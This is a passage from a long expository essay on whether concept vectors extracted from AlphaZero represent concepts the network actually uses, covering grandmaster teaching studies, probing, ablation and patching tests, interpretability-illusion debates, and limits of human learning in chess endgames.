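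This pair would rule out only the cruder idea. A strong player might still get both positions right by calculation, without learning any new concept, so researchers should use several pairs and compare players who had the lesson with players who had not. They should also check that the vector's scores change between the two positions. AlphaZero might change its move for some other reason, and the pair would then test general chess knowledge rather than knowledge of this concept.

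The lesson would also improve if it included near misses, which are similar positions where the concept does not apply. The grandmasters in Phase 2 saw positions where the concept applied and lines that AlphaZero had rejected, but no near misses. Schut and colleagues suggest that in future, players could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. A player who suspected that the h6 pawn was essential could move it back and check. Players could then test their own ideas of what the concept might be, including ones that no researcher had considered.

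### What the chess puzzles had in common

For each concept, the researchers used one vector to select all the puzzles, then divided them at random into lesson and test puzzles. Any regularity in the whole set will therefore tend to appear in both groups, even if it is unrelated to AlphaZero's concept. A player who learns the regularity in Phase 2 can use it in Phase 3.

Schut and colleagues argue that the vector connects the puzzles for one concept, because it came from games in which AlphaZero carried out similar plans. The inequalities alone are weak support for this. The preprint describes lines five or ten moves deep and a pool of 30,000 positions. A meaningless vector that satisfied each inequality half the time, independently, would satisfy five in a row in one position out of 32, or about 940 positions in the pool. The real number would probably be higher, since successive positions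 in a line resemble each other. The machine students give better support, because what they learned from one half of the prototypes helped them with the other half. But they could have learned it from a feature that no person would notice, and people could have learned from a different feature that the network did not use.

One obvious alternative to the program's concept is the rule "prefer the quiet manoeuvre". For the concept that one grandmaster seemed to learn best, Schut and colleagues describe two lesson puzzles and both of the test puzzles that the player solved. The lesson moves were 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2. The solved test moves were 24.Bb3, which forces a Black rook onto a more passive square, and 22...Bc6, which discourages White from advancing a pawn to f4. None of the four is a capture or a check, and three are bishop moves. All four limit or weaken the opponent before starting anything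 active. Chess players call preventing the opponent's plans "prophylaxis", and every grandmaster knows how to look for prophylactic moves. A grandmaster could have solved both test puzzles by remembering to do so.

Another grandmaster's comments show how a player might learn this rule. In one puzzle, the player sacrificed a bishop with Bxh7, which leads only to a draw, and admitted to "getting addicted to more forced attacking lines". AlphaZero instead moves a pawn one square, to f3, and keeps its advantage. After seeing this, the player called AlphaZero's choice "completely positional play" and their own sacrifice "too emotional". The obvious lesson is to resist the sacrifice and improve the position. That lesson would apply to puzzles for many concepts, though it may be excellent advice.

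A preference for quiet moves would not solve every puzzle. In a puzzle for another concept, AlphaZero offers a knight with 21.Nc5, a move the grandmaster found and called "by far the best". To find out whether players had learned more than this preference, researchers could select prototypes of the first concept where AlphaZero starts with a capture or a sacrifice, and see whether players improved on those as well.

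The grandmasters were more likely to learn broad rules like this one because they did not know which puzzles belonged together. There are 5,775 ways to divide 12 puzzles into three groups of four, and the players didn't know to look for three groups. A player who never found the right division could still learn what most of the 12 solutions had in common, which would be more general than any of the three concepts.

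The preprint contains some evidence from machine students that lessons can be more specific. Schut and colleagues trained students on one concept and tested them on others, some linked to it in the graph of concepts and some not. They show results for two concepts, each with five linked and five unlinked ones, and compare them with students trained on random data. The students did significantly better on the linked concepts, so they had learned more than how to play well in general. But a student can therefore improve on one concept's puzzles by learning a related concept. If the same is true of people, a grandmaster's improvement may show only that they learned something related to the program's concept.

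### When matching AlphaZero is not better play

In one of the puzzles, Black is to move in a drawn endgame, with queens still on the board. AlphaZero advances a pawn to g4. The pawns come off, Black's queen starts giving checks, and the game ends in a draw. The grandmaster understood this perfectly well and objected to it:

> "Practically definitely a wrong move."

The player explained that many moves keep the draw, but only moves like g4 give White no chance to go wrong. Moving the queen to d2 would keep the game complicated at no risk to Black, and White might make a mistake.

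Schut and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different aims. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it assumes an opponent of equal strength and rates all drawing moves equally. Human players expect their opponents to make mistakes. Suppose White would lose after Qd2 one time in ten. AlphaZero scores a draw as 0 and a win as 1, so against such an opponent Qd2 is worth 0.1 on average and g4 is worth 0. Against a perfect opponent, both are worth 0.

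If this position appeared in a test, a player who had learned to choose g4 would gain a point by making a worse practical decision. The grandmaster would lose a point for choosing Qd2, even though they understood AlphaZero's idea and called it "a very clear and important theme to understand". Players can therefore learn from AlphaZero without choosing its moves, and matching its moves more often does not always mean they have improved at chess.

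The position does separate two ways of judging a move, by the result against an equal opponent and by the chances against a fallible one. A player who switched to g4 would probably have adopted something of AlphaZero's outlook. In other drawn positions, the choice of move shows almost nothing about what the player learned. In one, AlphaZero plays its rook to d1, while the grandmaster considered moving the rook or the king to e1. Schut and colleagues present this puzzle as a shortcoming of their selection method, because many other moves were viable and the concept is hard to see in the one AlphaZero chose.

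### Applying a concept without stating it

If players could say what they had learned, comparing it with AlphaZero's concept would be much easier. But the researchers could not say exactly what their own two main examples have in common, and Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word.

Chess players discussing the article on Lichess noticed the same difficulty. One could not find a theme connecting the two positions and asked whether something impossible to articulate is really a concept, or only a "random amalgamation of information inside AZ's weights". Another thought it might be a combination of several familiar concepts, and that people would need more examples to identify it. A third pointed out that players may act on ideas for a long time before they can put them into words.

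A person can surely have a concept without being able to state it, though that is a separate issue from whether the vector represents a single concept or a jumble. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but most of them could not give the rule for ordering adjectives. We credit them with knowing it because, over thousands of cases, they get new phrases right and notice when somebody else gets one wrong. Much of a grandmaster's skill is tacit in the same way.

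When a skill is tacit, people's answers are the only evidence of what they learned, so we need more answers, on better-chosen problems, than if they could state a rule. With a stated rule, we could work out what it implies for any case and look for counterexamples. Two correct answers out of four puzzles are far less evidence than we normally have when we conclude that someone knows a rule of grammar. The grandmaster may still have learned AlphaZero's concept, but nobody could tell from so few answers.

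Stating a rule would not exclude every other concept people might learn either, because they still have to interpret the words. A description helps only if it is specific enough that it could be wrong about some positions. "Exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term purposes" fits so many plans that players who accept it could still disagree about most positions.

Requiring players to match the move may also be too strict a test of tacit knowledge. Schut and colleagues report that in Phase 3 the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played a different one, and the researchers counted these answers as incorrect. Some of these players may have recognised the idea but trusted their old habits more. Others may have listed every reasonable move.

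A sorting task would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could teach the same concept to two grandmasters separately, then show each of them a mixture of new prototypes and near misses and ask which belong with the positions they had studied. The players wouldn't need to name the concept or find the best move. If their choices matched the vector's classifications, they would probably have learned something close to the concept it represents. If their choices matched each other's but not the vector's classifications, they would have learned a concept that comes naturally to people instead of AlphaZero's.

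## Tests of faithfulness and causal role, and how they compare

If two grandmasters sort new positions exactly as a concept vector does, they have probably learned the concept it represents, but AlphaZero may still choose its moves without using that concept. Researchers found the vector by comparing lines that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and a vector can separate those lines without influencing the choice. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether AlphaZero uses the concept.

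### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual reference for "faithfulness" is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility. They also warn against using people's performance on a task as evidence of faithfulness. If a model is usually right and its explanations persuade people to follow it, people will do better even when the explanations misdescribe the model.

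They had in mind people who use a system's help while they work, whereas the grandmasters had to solve new puzzles without help. The warning still applies, though, because AlphaZero is nearly always right about chess. A lesson that persuades players to think more like AlphaZero will therefore tend to help them, even if the lesson describes the network incorrectly.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. For example, a concept vector could explain AlphaZero's middlegame play well but its endgames poorly.

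It is also unclear whether an explanation of AlphaZero should be faithful to its network or to its search. The concept vectors come from the network's activations, but the grandmasters had to match the move that the search chose. A vector might describe the network well but have little to do with a move that the search found by calculation.

### Probing for information

A probe is a simple formula that tries to calculate a concept from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues trained one for each concept, at each layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. They typically used 100,000 positions from human games for training and another 30,000 for testing. For a concept with a numerical value, such as Stockfish's score for king safety, they measured success by

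$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $c_i$ is the concept's value in position $i$, $g_i$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always gives the average scores 0.

A high probe score may be weak evidence of what the network has learned, because some concepts, such as whether a player has two bishops, are easy to read from the raw list of pieces. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the input and on the activations of a network with random parameters. For many concepts, both kinds of probe scored poorly. Scores for the network being trained also stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose steeply over the first ten or so of its twenty blocks, then levelled off in the later blocks. The trained network was evidently calculating something close to these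 concepts.

AlphaZero's activations did not always closely match Stockfish's concepts. During training, Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict from the activations, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In twelve of them, the probe's estimate favoured White much more than Stockfish's score did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula scored the pieces on the board, while AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflected the coming capture. The probe was measuring a different concept that agrees with Stockfish's score in most positions.

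Even a perfect probe would not show that AlphaZero uses what the probe finds. Suppose a layer has two activations that are always equal and both measure king safety, but later layers use only the first. A probe could calculate king safety perfectly from the second, which has no effect on any move. McGrath and colleagues say that such concept methods show correlation, not causation.

The search for new concept vectors has the same weakness. In the invented layer, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) separate the chosen lines from the rejected ones equally well and have the same L1 norm, so the search could return either. If it returned (0, 1), the prototypes would be the same and the grandmasters would learn just as much from them. But the vector would point to an activation that does not affect AlphaZero's choice.

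### Comparing probes with behaviour in Hex

A further test, beyond probes, is whether a program acts on the information that probes find. Lovering, Forde and colleagues ran this test in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* on versions of AlphaZero trained to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges with an unbroken chain. One simple concept in the game is the bridge, which is two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

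For each of nine such concepts, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered, and trained probes to tell them apart. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but made the boards meaningless as Hex positions. They then subtracted a probe's accuracy on the rearranged boards from its accuracy on the real ones. The correction was large for two patterns that occur along the edges. Probes recognised these easily even on the rearranged boards, perhaps because they can appear in few places.

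The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. On the boards for concepts that help to connect pieces, AlphaZero would win if it made the move the concept required and lose otherwise. By the end of training, it used all of these concepts to win. It did worse with dead cells, where a move is wasted because the cell cannot affect the result whoever fills it. The fully trained program still made such moves in a quarter of the tests, and dead cells were also harder to detect with probes. Lovering and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero has no reason to avoid a wasted move if it will win anyway. They say people who learn from machines will have to consider that a concept useful to people may matter less to AlphaZero.

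During training, AlphaZero's behaviour began to improve before the probes' results did. The search found the right moves first, and the network came to represent the concepts as it trained on those moves. For a while, AlphaZero acted on bridges even though probes found little trace of them in the network. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that the whole program lacks a concept, since the search may supply it.

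Lovering and colleagues note that all their tests of connecting concepts could be described as "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain", so a program that had learned only this general idea might do well on many of them. However, pass rates differed between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern mattered. The researchers also say they did not show that AlphaZero makes a mistake on a board when it fails to recognise a concept there. Showing this would require changing the network's representation and observing the move.

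Behavioural tests are harder to build for superhuman concepts. Hex players know what a bridge requires, so the researchers could write down the correct reply. If no human knows the concept, researchers can only take the correct replies from the program's own play, which is also what the test is supposed to explain.

### Changing the network

In a causal test, researchers change a network's activations while it runs and see how this affects its output. There are three common ways to do this. Let $z$ be the activations of one layer and $v$ a concept vector of length 1.

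In ablation, researchers remove the concept and leave everything else as it was:

$$z' = z - (v^{\top} z)\,v.$$

In steering, they add some of the concept, with a number $\beta$ that sets how much:

$$z' = z + \beta v.$$

For example, if $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (5, 0), the position scores 3 for the concept. Ablation changes the activations to (3.2, −2.4), which score 0. Steering with $\beta = 2$ changes them to (6.2, 1.6), which score 5. If the network uses the concept, ablation should make it act as if the concept were absent from the position, and steering as if there were more of it.

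In activation patching, researchers run the network on two positions that differ in some important respect, copy some of the activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

Any of the three tests would show that the network doesn't use the second copy of king safety. Setting that activation to zero changes no moves, even though a probe scores perfectly on it. But a network may still use a concept when an ablation has no effect. If the later layers used whichever of the two activations was larger, removing one would have no effect because they would use the other. Schut and colleagues looked for one concept to explain each plan but note that a plan may involve several, so AlphaZero might still follow the same plan after one of them is removed.

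The best-known causal study of a chess network is *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner and colleagues. They studied Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. Leela's network is a transformer that has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They chose puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not, and paired each with a slightly altered position in which the solution no longer works. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the run on the altered position into the run on the original puzzle.

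Patching made little difference for most squares, but an unusually large one for the square where the player's *second* move of the winning line would land, two half-moves after the move Leela was choosing. The network was therefore using information about a future move. Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. In positions with a single best line, a probe predicted the player's second move correctly 92 percent of the time. The probe alone would have left open whether Leela used this information, while patching would have shown that a square mattered but not what the network represented there.

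Cruz's *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and along more than one line of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read off the move that Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. Sometimes a middle layer gave the correct solution to a puzzle, but later layers replaced it with a wrong move, which Leela then played.

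These studies concern look-ahead, which chess players already understand. Jenner and colleagues could predict which square should matter because they knew the winning line and what it means to plan a second move. To run causal tests of an unfamiliar concept, researchers need another source of predictions.

### Amplifying concepts in AlphaZero

In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues report a causal test of this kind on AlphaZero. They amplified concept vectors inside the network, a form of steering, and examined the effect on its play. The concepts were themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a public collection of chess puzzles that people have sorted by strategic idea, such as placing a knight on a square where pawns cannot attack it. If the vector for that theme represents something AlphaZero uses, amplifying it should make the network more likely to choose moves that fit the theme.

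People had already labelled all of these themes, so none was superhuman. The main text of the published version doesn't report amplifying the concepts that the grandmasters studied. In it, Schut and colleagues say that one limit of concept-based explanations is the difficulty of establishing causal links to a model's predictions. The experiment can support the general method, since a method that finds usable vectors for known themes may also find them for unknown ones. But the method also returns many vectors that represent nothing general, and success with knight outposts doesn't show which of the new vectors those are.

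The preprint also doesn't describe a comparison with random directions. Pushing the network along a meaningless direction would probably make it play worse, so an improvement would be encouraging. But the researchers had to tune the amplification, and the best result from several strengths will tend to look good even for a useless vector. Tuning the strength of random vectors in the same way would show how much improvement to expect from tuning alone.

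A similar test on the grandmasters' concepts could be run without human labels. The researchers could take prototypes they had not used before, ablate the concept vector, and count how often the network's preferred move changes. They would repeat this on random positions and with a shuffled version of the vector. If AlphaZero uses the concept, ablating it should change more moves on the concept's prototypes than on random positions, and ablating the shuffled vector should not produce the same difference. Counting changed moves on the prototypes alone would prove very little for vectors from layer 23, which helps produce the move probabilities, because a large enough change in almost any direction so close to the output will alter some moves.

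### Objections to causal tests

Ablation and steering can put a network into a state that no chess position would produce. In the example above, ablation gave one activation a value of −2.4. In many networks activations cannot be negative, so the later layers would receive a value that never occurred in training, and the move might change only because the network had malfunctioned. Patching uses values from real positions, but it mixes values from two positions, and that mixture may not occur naturally either.

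Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe a subtler version of this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose a layer has two activations. The first varies with king safety, but the later layers ignore it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero in real positions. Neither gives the network any information about king safety. Suppose also that a position with an exposed king has activations (0, 0), one with a safe king has (2, 0), and researchers patch the direction halfway between the two axes, about (0.71, 0.71). Copying the safe-king position's score along this direction into the exposed-king position changes the latter's activations to (1, 1). The second activation is no longer zero, so the output changes.

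The direction passes both kinds of test, since a probe can decode king safety from it and patching it changes the output. But the patch has this effect only by activating a pathway that is never active in normal play.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues dispute the wider conclusion. They argue that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the researchers trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about how often the problem occurs, but the two-activation example shows that it can occur. Researchers can partly guard against it by checking how much each component of a direction varies in real positions.

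Another objection is that several incompatible explanations may pass the same causal test. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), examined networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. One such function, exclusive or, is true when exactly one of A and B is true. A network could calculate it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, and a causal test is supposed to reveal which steps the network takes.

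Causal tests often could not single out one explanation of these small networks. Different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, different algorithms could fit the same network, and one algorithm could fit different sets of activations. A layer with 16,384 activations probably allows many more alternatives than a network with a handful of units. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict and control the network, and that anyone who needs one should adopt stricter criteria.

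Sutter and colleagues' *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network. Researchers specify a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, change a variable in both, and check that the outputs still agree. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which amounts to assuming that concepts are directions, although the theory doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if translations can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to networks with random parameters, which could not do the task at all.

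The result doesn't apply directly to Schut and colleagues' concepts, because a concept vector is a linear translation. But it shows that passing a causal test would mean nothing without the assumption of linearity. That assumption may also cause researchers to miss or distort any concept that AlphaZero does not encode as a direction.

One answer is to require that an explanation work in new cases. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard defend the theory of causal abstraction and argue that questions about what a system represents are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A very complicated translation can fit any set of cases that researchers have already seen, but there is no reason to expect it to fit new ones. For AlphaZero, researchers would fix the vector and the strength of the change, write down what should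 happen, and only then run the network on new positions. Several vectors might still pass, so rival concepts are a problem for tests of the network as well as for tests of people.

### Faithful or not, learnable or not

An explanation can be only faithful, only learnable, both, or neither. Small programs give the clearest examples because people can read the programs in full.

| | Learnable | Not learnable |
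|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Metagol's four rules for "grandparent" | A complete list of AlphaZero's parameters |
| Not faithful | "A parent of a parent", as an account of Metagol's program | Prototypes of a random vector, presented as AlphaZero's concept |

Metagol's four rules were the program itself, but the program had no category of parent. A random vector does not describe anything AlphaZero computes, and Schut and colleagues say the vector's prototypes would not improve a machine student.

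The learnability criterion accepts both explanations in the left-hand column and rejects both in the right-hand one, so it will tend to make mistakes about the program, such as approving "a parent of a parent" and rejecting the list of parameters. A good causal test sorts explanations by row. It could eliminate a vector that only happened to pick out instructive positions, which the grandmasters' scores could not do, but it might approve a vector whose prototypes no person could learn from.

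The main concern in the chess study is the bottom-left cell. The teachability filter and the grandmasters' lessons both tested for usefulness, so a concept vector that picked out instructive positions without representing anything AlphaZero uses would have had a good chance of passing both.

### How much a gain tells us about the program

Bayes' theorem shows how far a gain in human play should change our minds about the program. All the probabilities in this comparison are invented. Suppose that a vector is as likely as not to represent a concept AlphaZero uses. If it does, players taught with its prototypes have an 80 percent chance of improving. If it does not, they still have a 60 percent chance, because they may benefit from practice, priming or simply seeing strong moves. After they improve, the probability that the vector represents a concept AlphaZero uses is

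$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.57.$$

The improvement has raised the probability from 50 to 57 percent. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two chances, here $0.8 / 0.6 \approx 1.3$. If the players had not improved, the ratio would have been $0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5$, and the probability would have fallen to 33 percent. With these numbers, a failure would change the probability more than a success would.

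A larger study of the same design would make us more certain that the lesson helped, but a gain might be even weaker evidence of why. With hundreds of players, even a small benefit from practice would almost always show up as a gain. The two chances might then be 99 and 95 percent, and a gain would raise the probability only to 51 percent.

Other kinds of evidence could have better ratios.

| Result | Chance if AlphaZero uses the concept | Chance if it does not | Probability afterwards, starting from 50% |
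|---|---|---|---|
| Players improve after the lesson | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| They improve more than players taught with a random vector | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Ablating the vector changes moves mainly on its own prototypes | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The 20 percent in the last row allows for interventions that mislead. If the second and third results were independent, together they would raise the probability to about 90 percent. One result comes from people and the other from the network, so they are less likely to share a flaw than two studies of people would be. They could still share one if, for example, a vector measured something general, such as how sharply a good plan differs from a bad one. Its prototypes might then be unusually instructive and also unusually sensitive to ablation.

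The machine-student filter rejected 97.6 percent of candidate vectors, so the prior probability for an unfiltered vector should probably be well below 50 percent. If it is 10 percent, a gain measured without a control would raise it only to 13 percent.

We can't calculate from these numbers how likely it is that the study found AlphaZero's concepts, because nobody taught grandmasters with a useless vector to see how often they would improve. But the grandmasters' improvement is strong evidence about the network only if they would probably not have improved with a useless vector, and the evidence from Go makes that hard to believe.

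### Testing people and the program together

A causal test can show that a vector affects AlphaZero's moves, and a lesson can show that people learn something from its prototypes, but the tests so far don't show whether people learn the same thing that affects the moves. In a joint test, people who have studied a concept would predict how AlphaZero's move changes when researchers alter the concept's vector.

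Metagol again shows why this is informative, because a student who had learned the four rules could predict what the program gets wrong when an engineer deletes one of them, while a student who had learned "a parent of a parent" could not.

For AlphaZero, researchers might choose two concepts, A and B, and use prototypes to teach each to a separate group of players. They would then ablate one concept's vector at a time and look for new positions where the network's top move changes. The players would see each position with both moves marked and try to tell which came from the original network and which from the altered one. In other positions, the researchers would steer the network toward the concept instead of ablating it. They should choose moves of similar quality where possible, so that players can't answer by assuming that the altered network plays the worse move.

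Strong players may do fairly well at this without having learned either concept, so the overall score matters less than its pattern. Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of correct answers from players who studied concept $i$ when the researchers altered concept $j$. The quantity to measure is

$$J = (a_{AA} - a_{BA}) - (a_{AB} - a_{BB}).$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each group gets 68 percent right when the researchers alter the concept it studied and 55 percent when they alter the other. Then $J = (68 - 55) - (55 - 68) = 26$ percentage points. If the lessons had taught only general things about AlphaZero's style, both groups would do about equally well on both concepts, and $J$ would be close to zero. Detecting a $J$ of 26 points would take about 116 answers for each of the four combinations of group and altered concept, and more if each player's answers tend to be right or wrong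 together.

A clearly positive $J$ would be hard to explain unless the players had learned something specific to each vector and each vector affected the network's moves in a way that matched what they had learned. It would support both of the last two premises, that people acquired the concept the explanation picks out and that the program uses it. It would not fully rule out the problem that Makelov and colleagues describe, because altering a vector might activate a pathway that normal play never uses. But the players learned from AlphaZero's normal play, so they would have no obvious way to predict its effects if such a pathway were activated.

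The test would be simplest to run on the network without its search. Otherwise, the search may find the original move again by calculation, as the Hex program's search found moves before its network had learned the concepts behind them. However, the grandmasters studied lines produced by the search, so some of what they learned may not be visible in the network's first preference.

Before the researchers alter the vector, players could refine their idea of the concept by trying their own moves against AlphaZero, as Schut and colleagues suggest.

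Failure would be harder to interpret. The vector might play no part in AlphaZero's choices, which the researchers could check separately by ablating it. If ablation had the expected effect, the players might have learned a rival concept, or they might have learned the right one but found it too hard to imagine how AlphaZero would play without it. They might also be unable to learn the concept from any number of prototypes.

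## Concepts that people cannot learn

If players study a concept's prototypes and do no better afterwards, the explanation fails the learnability criterion, but it may still be correct. When a grandmaster did not learn AlphaZero's concept about gaining space, Schut and colleagues wrote that the concept "may be inherently difficult and require further examples to learn". Inherent difficulty and too few examples are separate possible causes, because more examples may not help with a concept that is difficult in itself.

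### Why a lesson might fail

When people fail to learn a concept, the vector may not represent anything the program uses. If it does, the lesson may be badly designed, or the learners may lack the background or time for it. The concept may also be one that no person can learn. Researchers can change one thing at a time to find the cause.

| Possible cause | What researchers could do | Result that would support it |
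|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanation | Ablate the vector in the network | The program's moves on the prototypes hardly change |
| Poor teaching | Teach similar players with near misses, comments or a better order | The new group improves |
| Unsuitable learners | Give the same lesson to players with more or different experience | The new players improve |
| Too little time | Add hours and examples | Scores rise with study |
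| A concept beyond people | All of the above | Ablation changes the moves as expected, but no change to the lesson helps |

Researchers can conclude that a concept is beyond people only by ruling out other causes of the failure to learn it, so the conclusion stays provisional. The chess study ruled out few of them. The grandmaster who missed the space concept had seen four examples of it and had a fixed amount of time to study them along with the puzzles for other concepts. Schut and colleagues say unlimited time might have produced deeper insights.

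The causes can also combine. In the faulty-circuit trial by Ai, Langer and colleagues, only the short explanations seemed to help, and they seemed to help only people who had started well. If that pattern is real, the weaker starters might need both a different lesson and more preparation. Changing only one would then make the strategy look harder to learn than it is.

### Four senses of "cannot"

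When people call a concept unlearnable, they may only mean that nobody can learn it in the time available. For example, nobody learns chess endings in an hour, but many people learn them in a few years.

They may mean that people cannot use the concept without written aids. Hardly anyone can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head, but most people who went to school can do it on paper, and we would normally say they know how to multiply. Tournament players may not make notes or move the pieces to try out a line, so a concept that requires either would not help them during a game. They could use it to analyse positions at home.

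People may also be unable to learn a concept until they have new words for it. A chess beginner who has never heard of a pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, will find many strong moves baffling. Teaching them that word may help more than showing them several pages of moves.

The strongest claim is that people could not learn a concept, whatever time, tools and words they had. No experiment can establish this directly, because every failure happens under particular conditions and someone can always propose better ones. The claim needs a further argument, such as one about the limits of human memory.

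### Two bishops against a knight

Computers have worked out the correct result of every position in some chess endings, so if an expert fails to master one of these endings, a false explanation is not the reason. For more than a century, players believed that a king and knight could usually hold out against a king and two bishops by retreating to a defensive position that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983, computer scientist Ken Thompson computed the whole ending and found that the bishops generally win, although capturing the knight can take up to 66 moves. In practice, some of these wins might end as draws, because a player can normally claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

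*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes an expert's attempt to learn this ending. Thompson gave Michie's group his database. John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending and was later tested on it. He could not master all of it, but they judged that he had achieved "at least partial mastery".

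It would be hard to find a better-qualified learner than Roycroft or more reliable answers. But a player can learn from such a database only whether a position is won, how many moves the win takes and which move is best. The database doesn't divide the win into stages or include explanations of what either side is trying to achieve. Roycroft's result therefore shows that an outstanding expert did not come to understand the ending completely on his own. He might have done better if somebody had found the right concepts and taught them to him.

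This difference between inventing a concept and learning it matters for Michie and Hayes-Michie's project. They were looking for domains they called ultra-complex, where no effective human concepts exist or experts could not construct any. They hoped that machines would construct the concepts and teach them to the experts. This hope is reasonable because very few people could have invented calculus, but millions have learned it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's prototypes had the harder task of working out each concept for themselves from a few examples.

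Because Roycroft had partly succeeded, Michie and Hayes-Michie moved on to an ending they considered even less accessible, two bishops against a queen. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be published. Michie and Hayes-Michie wrote that the other ten seemed awed by the problem's complexity. Their silence is weak evidence of this, because busy grandmasters might ignore such a request for many reasons.

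There is better evidence that people can learn part of the bishops-against-knight ending. *A Database as a Second* (a second is an assistant who helps a chess player prepare) describes a game between Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman at the Linares tournament in 1992. They paused the game in a position that could lead to this ending. Timman studied published computer analysis before play resumed, and he won. Preparing for one game requires far less than mastering the whole ending, but he evidently learned enough to beat another grandmaster. According to the article, endgame databases had otherwise had little effect on grandmaster play.

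A computer can solve the ending by starting from positions that White has already won and working backwards. If White is to move, a position is a win if at least one move leads to a position already known to be won. If Black is to move, it is a win for White if every move leads to such a position. The computer repeats these two steps until it finds no more wins. A chess player could learn this procedure in a few minutes but could never carry it out mentally. Michie and Hayes-Michie estimate that the ending with the queen has about a hundred million positions, even after allowing for symmetry.

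### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues treat learning a rule and using it as separate difficulties. In their theory of the cognitive window, explanations based on logic programs, such as Metagol's rules, must meet two conditions to help people.

One condition limits how much people have to learn. Ai and colleagues picture a learner as searching through possible programs for one that fits the examples. Suppose that a program has $n$ clauses, each clause follows one of $m$ templates and has at most $j$ conditions, and there are $p$ predicates to build them from. The size of the search is then about

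$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}.$$

A group can manage a search only up to a bound, $B$, set by the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can understand. Ai and colleagues conjecture that an explanation will do harm ($E_{ex} < 0$) if it requires a larger search than $B$. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) attributes the harm to a search too large for working memory.

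The other condition limits how much work it can take to apply a rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols a person has to keep track of. A board with nine squares counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square. Finding a legal move takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer with the old and new boards, and 1 for confirming that the move works. They conjecture that an explanation will not help ($E_{ex} \leq 0$) if using it takes at least as much work as solving the problem from the minimum necessary knowledge.

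The researchers first tested explanations of noughts and crosses on university students, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. They found no consistent effect, and thought this was because the adults already knew the game too well and the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. Because neither group was suitable, the results are weak evidence of whether the explanations were good.

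The next experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses called the Island Game. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this. A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's own marks in a line whose third square is empty.

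A player can win in two moves by making a move that leaves them with exactly two pairs and their opponent with none. The opponent then has no immediate win and can block only one of the pairs. A player can win in three moves by creating exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, while making sure that a two-move win is still available after the block.

Ai and colleagues analysed the results of 58 people recruited online whose initial scores were close to the average. During training, everyone saw which moves were correct. Half of them, chosen at random, also received explanations of MIPlain's rules in words and pictures. On positions with a two-move win, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028). On one-move wins, the explanations made no difference. On three-move wins, performance fell after people studied the explanations (p = 0.005).

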